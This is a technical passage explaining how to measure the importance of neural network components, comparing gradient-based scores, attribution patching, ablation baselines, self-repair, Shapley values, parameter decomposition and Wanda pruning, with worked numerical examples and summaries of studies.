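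Optimal Brain Damage assumes that removing a weight from a trained network can only raise the loss. Molchanov and colleagues object that deep networks contain neurons whose removal lowers the loss. In their ResNet-18, Optimal Brain Damage's squared scores had a rank correlation of 0.901 with the measured effects of removal, close to the 0.924 for their own first-order score. Yet Optimal Brain Damage pruned badly without retraining. It uses signed scores for pruning, so it first removes components whose second derivative is negative.

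The success of a first-order score in a trained network needs an explanation, since the average gradient is supposed to vanish. The answer lies in the order of squaring and averaging. Put a gate of 1 on the term w·x of the linear unit. On a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is −e·w·x. Its average is zero, but if the errors are independent of x and have variance σ², the average of its square is

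σ² · w² · E[x²]

This is 2σ² times the increase in loss from removing a term, so both scores rank the terms in the same order. Molchanov and colleagues generalize the connection using Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply the likelihood responds to a parameter. If the unit fits every example perfectly, σ² is zero and the squared gradient is uninformative too.

The choice of average therefore matters as much as the formula. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient. When it compares this score with the activation and the gradient separately, it averages the gradient's absolute value, because the plain average tends to zero. Across all neurons, the score rose with both factors. Among the lowest-scoring tenth, which pruning would remove first, the score followed the activation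 much more closely than the gradient.

### Saturation and reference points

Squaring doesn't help when the slope is nearly zero on every example. Suppose a gate of 0.1 multiplies a signal of 50 and the product passes through tanh, which levels off at 1 for large inputs. The output is tanh(5) ≈ 0.9999. Its derivative with respect to the gate is 50 · (1 − tanh²(5)) ≈ 0.0091, so the estimate, gradient times value, is about 0.0009. Setting the gate to zero changes the output by 0.9999, more than a thousand times the estimate.

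Adding a second-order term barely improves the prediction here. It raises the predicted change only from 0.0009 to 0.0054, because the curve is almost flat at this point and its second derivative is also tiny.

Integrated gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues used for feed-forward networks, avoids the problem because it measures the slope at many points between zero and the actual value. Along the gate, it computes

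0.1 · ∫₀¹ f′(0.1·α) dα = f(0.1) − f(0) = 0.9999

where f(g) = tanh(50·g). The equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, so with enough steps the method recovers the whole change. Here two evenly spaced midpoints give 0.71 and five give 0.998.

For a single gate this is unnecessary, because running the network once more with the gate at zero gives the same answer. The method is useful when many components change together, as the tokens' contributions did in that study, because the same few backward passes give every component's share. But each share is computed with all the components changing at once, so it may not equal the effect of removing that component alone.

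DeepLIFT reaches a similar result without the intermediate steps. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) compare each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as an image of zeros. They replace the slope of a nonlinear function with a multiplier, which is the change in the function's output from the reference divided by the change in its input. For tanh at an input of 5, with a reference of zero, the multiplier is 0.9999/5 ≈ 0.2, while the derivative is 0.00018. The multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule, and the contributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its output on the reference input.

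Inactive ReLU neurons show the benefit. Take the function

0.1 + 0.2·max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)

which reproduces the numbers in an example by Shrikumar and colleagues. With both inputs at −1, the ReLU outputs zero, the output is 0.1 and both gradients are zero. With both inputs at their reference of 0, the output is 0.5. DeepLIFT divides the difference of −0.4 in proportion to the inputs' effects on the sum, assigning −0.13 to x₁ and −0.27 to x₂. In a test on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect whether two short patterns occurred together. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns in the example they show, while gradient times input missed one of them.

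The scores depend on the reference. If the reference sets the gate to 0 and keeps the signal at 50, the gate receives the full 0.9999. If it sets both to 0, the rule that Shrikumar and colleagues suggest for products splits the credit equally, giving each about 0.5. The first reference measures the effect of closing the gate. The second divides the output between the gate and the signal, although removing either one would eliminate the whole output.

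### Attribution patching

Zero is often an unnatural value for an activation. Activation patching instead replaces the activation a with its value a′ on another input and records the change in an output measure M. Attribution patching estimates that change from the slope:

estimated change = ∇M · (a′ − a)

If a′ is zero, this is the negative of the gradient times the value. *RelP* (2025) reports that attribution patching requires two forward passes and one backward pass to produce estimates for all components. Exact patching requires a separate forward pass for each component.

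*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H contains the second derivatives of M. Approximating this term using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse, because that curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04). The error comes mainly from how later layers respond, which fits the earlier finding that removing normalisation from GPT-2 didn't make attribution patching more accurate.

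Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. The table shows four of the combinations. The correction adds the second-order term, either once or at each of five steps along the path from a to a′.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
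|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved the head to 12th. On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and doubled the error, because the difference between the activations was too large for a second-order expansion.

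The last two rows are harder to explain by curvature. Both the stepwise correction and integrated gradients, when applied to one component at a time, should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But the error stayed near 64 per cent on fact recall, and it was still about 18 per cent on the Pythia name task with around 40 backward passes per head. Either the output changes abruptly between the sampled points, or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the exact measurements.

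The correction also takes more computation than patching a component exactly. By Zhang and Wang's count, it needs one forward and two backward passes per component, whereas exact patching needs one forward pass. They recommend correcting only the components for which the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate, in absolute value, is high. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components with errors above half of the true effect, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of these had errors that large. For the saturated tanh gate, the ratio is 5, so the check would correctly flag the estimate of 0.0009, but the corrected value of 0.0054 would still be almost entirely wrong.

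*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) therefore measures the errors for some components exactly and tests whether these measurements can improve the estimates for the rest, taking into account the extra computation they require.

Validating the estimates on one model does not show that they are reliable in another, even one built for similar work. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. Leaving out one type of altered instruction raised the rank correlation in π0.5 from 0.097 to 0.251 but hardly changed the ordinary correlation.

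### Weight-adjusted gradients in language models

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) applies gradient times value to individual weights of language models, giving a weight θ the score −θ·∂L/∂θ. The paper proves that this score equals minus the derivative of the loss with respect to log|θ|, so it measures sensitivity to proportional changes. Multiplying each weight by its own factor 1 + ε, where ε is small, changes the loss by approximately the sum over all weights of −ε times the score.

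In the main experiment, Datta and colleagues scored all weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices of LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. The tasks covered programming, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and the gradients came from each task's evaluation set. They then set the weights with the lowest, the highest or the largest absolute scores to zero. For comparison, they selected the same number of weights by value alone or by gradient alone.

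LLaMA3.2-3B fell to near-zero accuracy on most tasks after losing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million. Removing the same numbers of weights selected by value alone or gradient alone did not consistently cause collapse. In one example, Qwen3-4B lost 8,000 weights and answered an arithmetic question by repeating a name indefinitely. All six versions with weights removed by value or gradient alone solved it.

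The weights selected for removal lay mostly in the last layers, but average absolute scores were highest in the early and middle layers. A layer's average therefore doesn't show whether it contains the weights with the most extreme scores. The signed scores averaged close to zero in every layer. One would expect this after training, because the sum of a layer's signed scores is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale of the whole layer. If that derivative were far from zero, multiplying all the layer's weights by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss.

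These experiments show that extreme scores can identify a set of weights whose removal is very damaging, but they provide much weaker evidence of how well the score predicts damage. Datta and colleagues report accuracy against the number of weights removed, not the correlation between a weight's score and the effect of removing it. They also removed the weights together, so the curves include interactions that a sum of individual scores ignores.

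Removal corresponds to ε = −1, so the predicted change in the loss equals the score. Removing the weights with the most negative scores should therefore improve the model, but the model collapsed in this case too. The theorem is about small ε, and a change of −100 per cent is far outside its range. The size of the score was still informative here, even though its sign was wrong. In another application, which used the scores to distribute extra expert modules over the layers, the lowest scores worked best for LLaMA3.2-3B and the largest absolute scores for Gemma3-12B.

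Datta and colleagues compressed models by storing most weights in 4 bits. They compared the score with a second-order measure as ways to choose which weight groups to keep at higher precision. The table gives the average share of programming problems solved, with standard errors over three runs.

| Choice of groups | LLaMA3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.2 ± 2.4 | 52.3 ± 0.2 |
| Magnitude | 29.7 ± 1.7 | 52.7 ± 0.4 |
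| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 34.8 ± 0.5 | 52.4 ± 1.5 |
| Weight-adjusted gradient | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 53.3 ± 1.3 |
| Both of the last two | 36.1 ± 0.4 | 53.6 ± 0.2 |

The weight-adjusted gradient leads Optimal Brain Surgeon by less than one percentage point in both models, well within the uncertainty. Its advantage over magnitude is clearer in LLaMA3.2-3B than in Gemma3-12B. The comparison doesn't include the gradient alone, so we can't tell from it whether multiplying by the weight helped.

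### Magnitude, gradient and their product

The work on weight-adjusted gradients suggests that combining magnitude and gradient works better than either alone. Molchanov and colleagues tested part of this claim more directly. They removed individual filters, the channels of a convolutional layer, from three image classifiers and measured how the loss changed. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the measured effect across all tested layers.

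| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| Batch normalisation gain | 0.807 | 0.257 | 0.597 |
| Gain times gradient | 0.866 | 0.968 | 0.434 |
| Gradient of a gate after the normalisation | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |

Multiplying by the gradient improved the prediction in five of six comparisons. The exception was the gain in DenseNet-201, which predicted better alone, probably because a filter's output also includes the shift that batch normalisation adds, and the gain's score ignores it. The gate's score includes both the gain and the shift, and reaches 0.932.

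That gate always has the value 1, so its gradient times its value equals its gradient. The most accurate score in the table can therefore be described as a pure gradient for the gate or as a gradient times value for the parameters behind it. The derivative describes a proportional change of the whole component, which is the important property. An ordinary weight's gradient has to be multiplied by the weight's value to describe a proportional change.

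When the tanh saturates, the product of a gate's value and its gradient can still fail to rank gates correctly, and so can each factor alone. In tanh(0.1·50) and tanh(0.1·1), both gates are 0.1, so their magnitudes don't distinguish them. The gradient and the product are both 109 times larger for the second gate, yet setting the first gate to zero changes the output by 1.00, while setting the second to zero changes it by only 0.10. Each gate's contribution before the tanh, 5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, gives the correct order.

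The claim is even weaker when the goal is a good network after pruning. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) correlated the scores of the removed parameters with the pruned network's final test accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation was −0.006 for magnitude (p = 0.91) and 0.046 for the first-order score. Neither differed significantly from zero, so the result supports neither score, although the paper treats the negative sign for magnitude as consistent with the reasoning behind magnitude pruning.

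## Removing or replacing a component

For the saturated gate, the derivative predicted that removal would change the output by 0.0009, but the actual change was 0.9999. To find errors like this, analysts alter the component's output, run the rest of the network and record how the result changes. The measured change depends on the value they substitute and on how much of the network they allow to change in response.

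### Choosing a replacement

The table shows five interventions on y = p + 0.1q, where q is independent of p and has mean 40 and standard deviation 30. They are ordered from the strongest assumption about what a missing component looks like to the weakest.

| Intervention | Question it answers | RMS change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Set q to zero | What does the whole term do, including its constant part? | 5 |
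| Set q to its average | What does the term's variation between inputs do? | 3 |
| Use q from another input | What if the term carries the wrong information? | 4.2 |
| Halve or double the gain | How does y depend on the term's strength? | 2.5 or 5 |
| Refit the rest without q | What can nothing else supply? | 3 |

Replacing a component's value with one from another input does more damage than replacing it with the average, because it removes the correct variation and adds an equal amount of incorrect variation, which multiplies the RMS by √2. Refitting can do no better here than add a constant 4. If p and q had a correlation of 0.5, a refitted coefficient on p could replace part of q's variation, and the RMS would fall to 2.6.

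Setting a component to zero assumes that zero is its neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the components behind particular tasks, calls zero arbitrary and repeats its main experiments using averages instead. In the first section's example with a constant 4 added to p, zeroing that constant moved y eight standard deviations from its usual value. A later layer that never received such values in training may respond unpredictably. In a transformer, all components share the residual stream, so zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that matter to it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for why more components must be kept when the rest are set to zero than when they are replaced with averages.

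Zero is a more natural replacement for weights, because their average is often close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) overwrote the same weights once with zeros and once with the matrix's average entry. The resulting changes in next-token probabilities differed by a median of only about 2 per cent.

A component's average output can also be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component outputs 1 or −1 equally often and the next layer squares that output, always getting 1. The average output is 0, so replacing the output with its average changes the square to 0 on every input. Replacing it with the component's output on another input leaves the square at 1.

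Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage into deletion, which is the loss of information about the current input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make later layers treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any training example. To limit it, Li and Janson use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants. In the squaring example, the best constants, 1 and −1, do no damage.

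The comparison of methods used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". Damage was the difference between the model's predictions with the component replaced and those of the complete model. A counterfactual replacement gives the component the value it has when the model processes the same sentence with other names.

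| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from another input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero would have avoided almost nine tenths of the damage, without giving the model any information about the input. Zeroing is therefore a poor measure of how much information a component supplies. Using the best constant can instead miss part of what a component contributes, because the constant supplies any fixed offset the later layers need. For example, if the network relies on a component only for a constant output of 4, replacing that output with 4 does no damage.

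A gain sweep avoids choosing a neutral value by multiplying the component's gain by several factors and recording the output at each. The table shows the output size for the term 0.1·q, the saturated gate tanh(0.1·50), and a branch that ends in an RMSNorm with gains of 1.

| Factor on the gain | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·q (RMS) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Saturated gate | 0 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
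| Branch ending in RMSNorm (RMS) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The term changes in proportion to its gain, so its values at any two gains determine the rest. For the other two components, halving and doubling have almost no effect, although a factor of 0 removes the whole output. The analyst must apply the factor after the RMSNorm to vary the strength of the normalised branch. Like zeroing, large factors can also take later layers outside their usual range.

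Retraining a network without the component lets the other parameters adapt to its absence. This shows whether a network needs the component to learn a task, but not whether an existing network uses it, since the retrained network may solve the task differently. The comparison also requires tuning both versions, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained language models without scale vectors. Otherwise, part of the difference may come from a badly chosen learning rate.

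### Direct effects and self-repair

Removing a component also changes the inputs of later components. To measure the total effect, analysts replace the component's output where it enters the residual stream and let every later layer recompute. The direct effect excludes these later responses. *Successor Heads* (2023) also describes an indirect effect, which analysts measure by letting the later layers respond to the replacement and then restoring the component's original output vector at the end. If a head adds 2 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 1.5, the direct effect is 2, the indirect effect is −1.5 and the total effect is 0.5.

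Researchers use the term self-repair when later components make up for part of a removal. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the removed head's attribution, which they call its direct effect. If a head has an attribution of 0.5 and replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

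One study replaced each attention head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens of The Pile for most models. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA models tested, later components compensated for the removal of many late-layer heads on the tokens where those heads' attribution was highest. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the logit rose after the removal of a head that had supported it. Removing an early-layer head often lowered the logit by more than the head's attribution, because later components depended on its output.

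Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head can shrink the divisor, which increases what the rest of the stream adds to the logit. The exact direct effect already includes this rescaling, so it counts as self-repair only in comparisons with attribution.

The baseline affects the amount of rescaling. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest attributions. The divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. They recommend either avoiding zero as a baseline or freezing the normalisation during the test. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for about 30 per cent of a head's attribution. They treat this figure as a rough guide because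 they limited the ratios to between 0 and 100 per cent to avoid extreme values.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally erase some of what a head writes. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In LLaMA-7B, the most active repairing neuron for one head made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's attribution in over 40 per cent of the cases tested. The neurons involved varied with the text. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

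The total effect of 0.3 in this example is correct but understates the head's contribution of 1. Reporting both numbers distinguishes a head whose output later neurons mostly erase from one that adds only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda think the problem is smaller when the goal is only to find the components a task uses, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. They also warn that some repair may be an artefact of giving the network activations that no real input would produce.

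### Redundancy and the Shapley value

Removing one component at a time fails to measure contributions when either of two components is enough to produce the output. Suppose the output is 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains. Both therefore get a score of 0, although removing them together changes the output from 1 to 0.

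The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It starts with no components, adds them one at a time, and scores each by the average change it makes to the result over all possible orders.

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The scores always add up to the difference between the complete network and the one with all the components removed. This also solves the earlier problem of variance shares that add up to more than 100 per cent. For p and q with a correlation of 0.5, averaging over the two orders changes the shares from 37 and 98 per cent to 20 and 80 per cent. But p's larger share comes from information it has in common with q, not from a larger contribution to the sum.

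The Shapley value also can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. If the output is 1 only when both A and B are present, each again receives ½, but now removing either one changes the output by 1. Reporting the effects of single removals alongside the Shapley values helps tell the two cases apart. Exact calculation requires the output for every subset of components, more than a million for 20 components, so larger studies usually have to sample subsets.

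Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used Shapley values to test whether large weights indicate important neurons. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared each hidden neuron's contribution to accuracy with the average absolute value of its incoming and outgoing weights. In networks of about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, weight size and importance were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was higher in larger networks. It was also high regardless of network size when training included an L1 penalty, which raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes small weights towards zero.

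Dixit and colleagues suggest that every neuron contributes in a network that is just large enough, whereas a larger network can rely on a few neurons that acquire large weights. Rescaling is another possible explanation if the neurons are ReLUs, because it can change a neuron's average weight without changing its contribution. An L1 penalty discourages large imbalances between incoming and outgoing weights. For a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight whose product is 6, the penalty is 200.03 if the weights are 200 and 0.03, but about 4.9 if both are √6. Regularisation could therefore make weight size more informative partly by putting the neurons on a common scale. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

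In the same networks, redundancy reduced the effect of removing neurons. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values from a layer of 200. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on their weights, but only to 50 per cent in networks trained without the penalty, which had spread the task over more neurons.

They also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which a router sends each token to a few of the feed-forward networks, or experts, in each layer. They ranked the experts using simple arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on school mathematics problems. The full model scored about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. With the 40 highest-ranked experts removed, the model solved none of the problems.

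### When gradients and removals disagree

Redundancy also complicates tests of gradient-based scores. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of 3 to 7 numbers, then tested them on lists of 8 to 11. Each model had 20 components, counting each head and each feed-forward layer separately. Ye ranked the components once by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and once by how much replacing each component's output with its average reduced accuracy.

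The rankings by removal and by gradient had an average correlation of 0.72 over nine training runs on reversal and 0.27 over ten runs on sorting. Correlations in individual sorting runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zeros gave averages of 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the disagreement. Ye uses "Hidden Heroes" for components that rank much higher by removal than by gradient, and "Gradient Bloats" for those that rank much higher by gradient. Among the attention heads on sorting, most Bloats were in the second layer and most Heroes were in the last, where gradients were less than a third as large.

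The next test removed up to two components of each kind together.

| Components removed | Change in accuracy, reversal | Change in accuracy, sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | −36.4 ± 22.8 points | −13.9 ± 9.4 points |
| Bloats | −10.1 ± 10.4 points | −25.4 ± 23.2 points |

On the sorting task, removing the supposedly unimportant Bloats did more damage on average than removing the Heroes. Removing the Bloats one at a time lowered performance by an average of 3.1 points each, but removing them all together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what would be expected from the individual results, but gets this figure by dividing the joint drop by the average individual drop rather than by their sum. With about 3.5 Bloat heads per run, the individual drops would add up to roughly 11 points, so the joint drop is about four times their sum.

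Ye concludes that the Bloats compensate for one another, but single removals can look harmless without any compensation. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the correct token's lead over its competitor, and everything else subtracts 1. The lead is 3. Without one head it is 1 and the answer is still correct, but without both it is −1 and the answer is wrong. Removing either head alone therefore raises the loss but doesn't change accuracy. Ye took gradients of the loss but measured removals by accuracy, so some of the disagreement between the two may come from using different output measures.

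The study therefore supports checking gradient rankings by removing components, both individually and jointly, but it doesn't show that removing them one at a time gives the true ranking. Its gradient score leaves out the component's value, so the result doesn't show how well gradient times value or attribution patching would have done. The models were tiny and trained only on these tasks, and Ye leaves tests on pretrained language models to future work.

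### Freezing the gate or the signal

Removing a gated branch doesn't show whether its gate or its signal causes the output to change between inputs. Suppose the gate g falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the signal u rises from 10 to 50. The product rises from 2 to 5. With Δ for the change in each factor and a bar for its average over the two inputs,

Δ(g·u) = Δg·ū + ḡ·Δu = −0.1·30 + 0.15·40 = −3 + 6 = 3

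Freezing one factor at its average isolates the other's effect on the product. If the gate stays at 0.15, the product rises by 6, from 1.5 to 7.5. If the signal stays at 30, the product falls by 3, from 6 to 3. The drop in the gate therefore offsets half of the increase due to the signal. Freezing measures only the effect of variation, so a gate that stayed at 0.1 would score 0. A gain sweep can measure how much that constant level matters.

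*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies this method to the feed-forward layers of small language models. Vicidomini used 250 pairs, each with a true and a false sentence that differ in one word, and found the direction in the residual stream that best separates the true sentences from the false ones. Readability is the probability that a true sentence scores higher than a false one along that direction, so 0.5 is chance. Readability peaked around the middle of each model, and the next few feed-forward layers reduced it. Over three layers after the peak, Vicidomini froze, at their average for each pair, either the gates or the signals the gates multiply.

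| Model | Readability, unaltered | Change with gates frozen | Change with signals frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.793 | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.551 | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.555 | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.765 | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.574 | +0.113 | +0.103 |

Freezing the signals restored at least twice as much readability as freezing the gates in six of the seven models tested, including two not shown. In TinyLlama, freezing the gates restored slightly more, but the difference of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.022 for a single readability score. The results suggest that the signals usually cause most of the loss of readability, but the tests covered only one kind of information in small models.

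Where the analyst freezes the gate can change the conclusion. These models compute the gate with a nonlinear function, and applying that function to an average generally gives a different result from averaging its outputs. When Vicidomini froze the input to that function instead of its output, the sign of the result reversed. In models that route tokens to experts, the two sentences may use different experts, so there may be no common gate to freeze.

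### Removal in any combination

Heads, neurons and gates are convenient units to remove, but a network's computations may not correspond to them. Parameter decomposition instead learns which parts of the weight matrices can be removed on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) divides each weight matrix into matrices called subcomponents, which add up to the original apart from a small remainder. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output.

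A second network estimates, for every token, how far each subcomponent can be scaled down without affecting the output. The output must stay nearly the same under any combination of the permitted removals, full or partial. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the sum by 5, so both count as important. In the earlier example, where either A or B is enough, removing one leaves the output unchanged but removing both does not, so at least one must count as important.

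Testing every combination of removals is impossible, so Braun and colleagues train with random removals and with adversarial ones, chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. Random removals raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27 per cent of its training computation.

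Adversarial removals did far more damage. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. The claim that the remaining subcomponents are unimportant therefore holds for typical removals but not for the worst ones.

One example shows how much the choice of test matters. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Braun and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, first without and then with adversarial removals.

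| Subcomponents found | "her" with only these active | With random removals of the others | With adversarial removals of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (search without adversarial removals) | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 (search with adversarial removals) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the prediction, and they give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. But this happens only because the test also removes subcomponents that favour other words. An adversary can keep the subcomponents that favour other words and remove the ones that counteract them. A small set that reproduces an answer is therefore not a complete account of how the network computes it. The 150 subcomponents do much better on the adversarial test but don't fully withstand it.

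It is unclear how strict the test should be. Braun and colleagues note that an adversary can combine small, accidental effects of unused subcomponents to change the output, so a reasonable decomposition would fail the test. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers might actually perform.

Decomposing parameters doesn't entirely avoid the problem of baselines either. Removing a subcomponent still replaces its output with zeros, although Braun and colleagues argue that the method spares them from choosing a replacement activation. In another example, where the model had to close an angle bracket, removing all but one of the selected output subcomponents in the last attention layer lowered the correct token's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. Braun and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets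 the typical size of activations, much as the constant term did in the simple sum.

The method is also difficult to apply to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single matrices from models as large as Qwen-3-8B by training the components to reproduce the matrix's own output. They left out the losses for independent removals because adding them had mixed or negative effects. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge picked out the text that didn't belong to a component 62 per cent of the time. With Braun and colleagues' method, the figure was 20 per cent, which is chance. This indicates that Cao and colleagues' components respond to recognisable kinds of text, but not that they can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

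## When a single weight or channel dominates

A language model has billions of weights, far too many to remove one at a time. Multiplying gain by signal gives each weight a much cheaper score. If W_ij connects input j of a matrix to output i, the score is

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where X_j lists the values of input j over all tokens of a calibration set, a small sample of text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed this score for pruning and named the method Wanda. A weight of 0.01 on an input of norm 1,000 scores 10, while a weight of 1 on an input of norm 2 scores 2. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.01 first, although its term is five times as large.

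The square of the score is the total squared change in output i from removing that weight alone. Apart from a constant factor, this is the second-order estimate of the increase in loss from removing the weight, with the error of that one output used as the loss. The score therefore does not account for how later layers use the output, or for cancellation between weights that feed the same output.

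Wanda compares scores only within each output, so pruning by 50 per cent deletes the lower-scoring half of every row of the matrix. This prevents rescaling from changing which weights are pruned. Multiplying one row of W_up by 100 multiplies every score in that row by 100, so their order stays the same. In W_down, the matching weights shrink by the same factor as their input grows, so their scores don't change. Folding a normalisation layer's gains into the weights that follow it leaves the scores unchanged for the same reason. A change of basis inside an attention head still changes the scores.

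Sun, Liu and colleagues used 128 sequences of web text as the calibration set. They pruned the layers in order, recomputed the inputs after each one, and did not retrain. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks after they removed half the weights.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.0% | 62.6% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Magnitude | 46.9% | 47.6% | 62.7% | 60.9% |
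| Wanda | 54.2% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| SparseGPT | 54.9% | 58.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% |

SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights, but Wanda's results are within a percentage point of SparseGPT's. Most of the improvement over magnitude pruning therefore doesn't require these extra steps.

The idea predates its use in language models. In *Neural Network Relief*, Dekhovich, Sluiter and colleagues (2021) average |weight × input| for each connection and divide by the neuron's total. They keep the strongest connections until their combined share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95 per cent. If four terms average 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1 and the bias is zero, the neuron keeps the first three at that threshold. With repeated retraining, this method reduced one image classifier to 1.9 per cent of its parameters and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage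 points.

The Wanda comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it covers models and pruning methods from 2023. Later compression results suggest that the harm from relying on magnitude depends on the model. In Datta and colleagues' test with 4-bit weights, magnitude was clearly worse than the weight-adjusted gradient in LLaMA3.2-3B but nearly as good in Gemma3-12B.

### When magnitude is a usable proxy

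Weight magnitude and the Wanda score rank the weights within each row of a matrix identically if all the matrix's inputs have the same norm. In large language models, these norms can differ greatly. Sun, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in models with about 6 billion parameters or more, a few features are around 100 times as large as typical ones.

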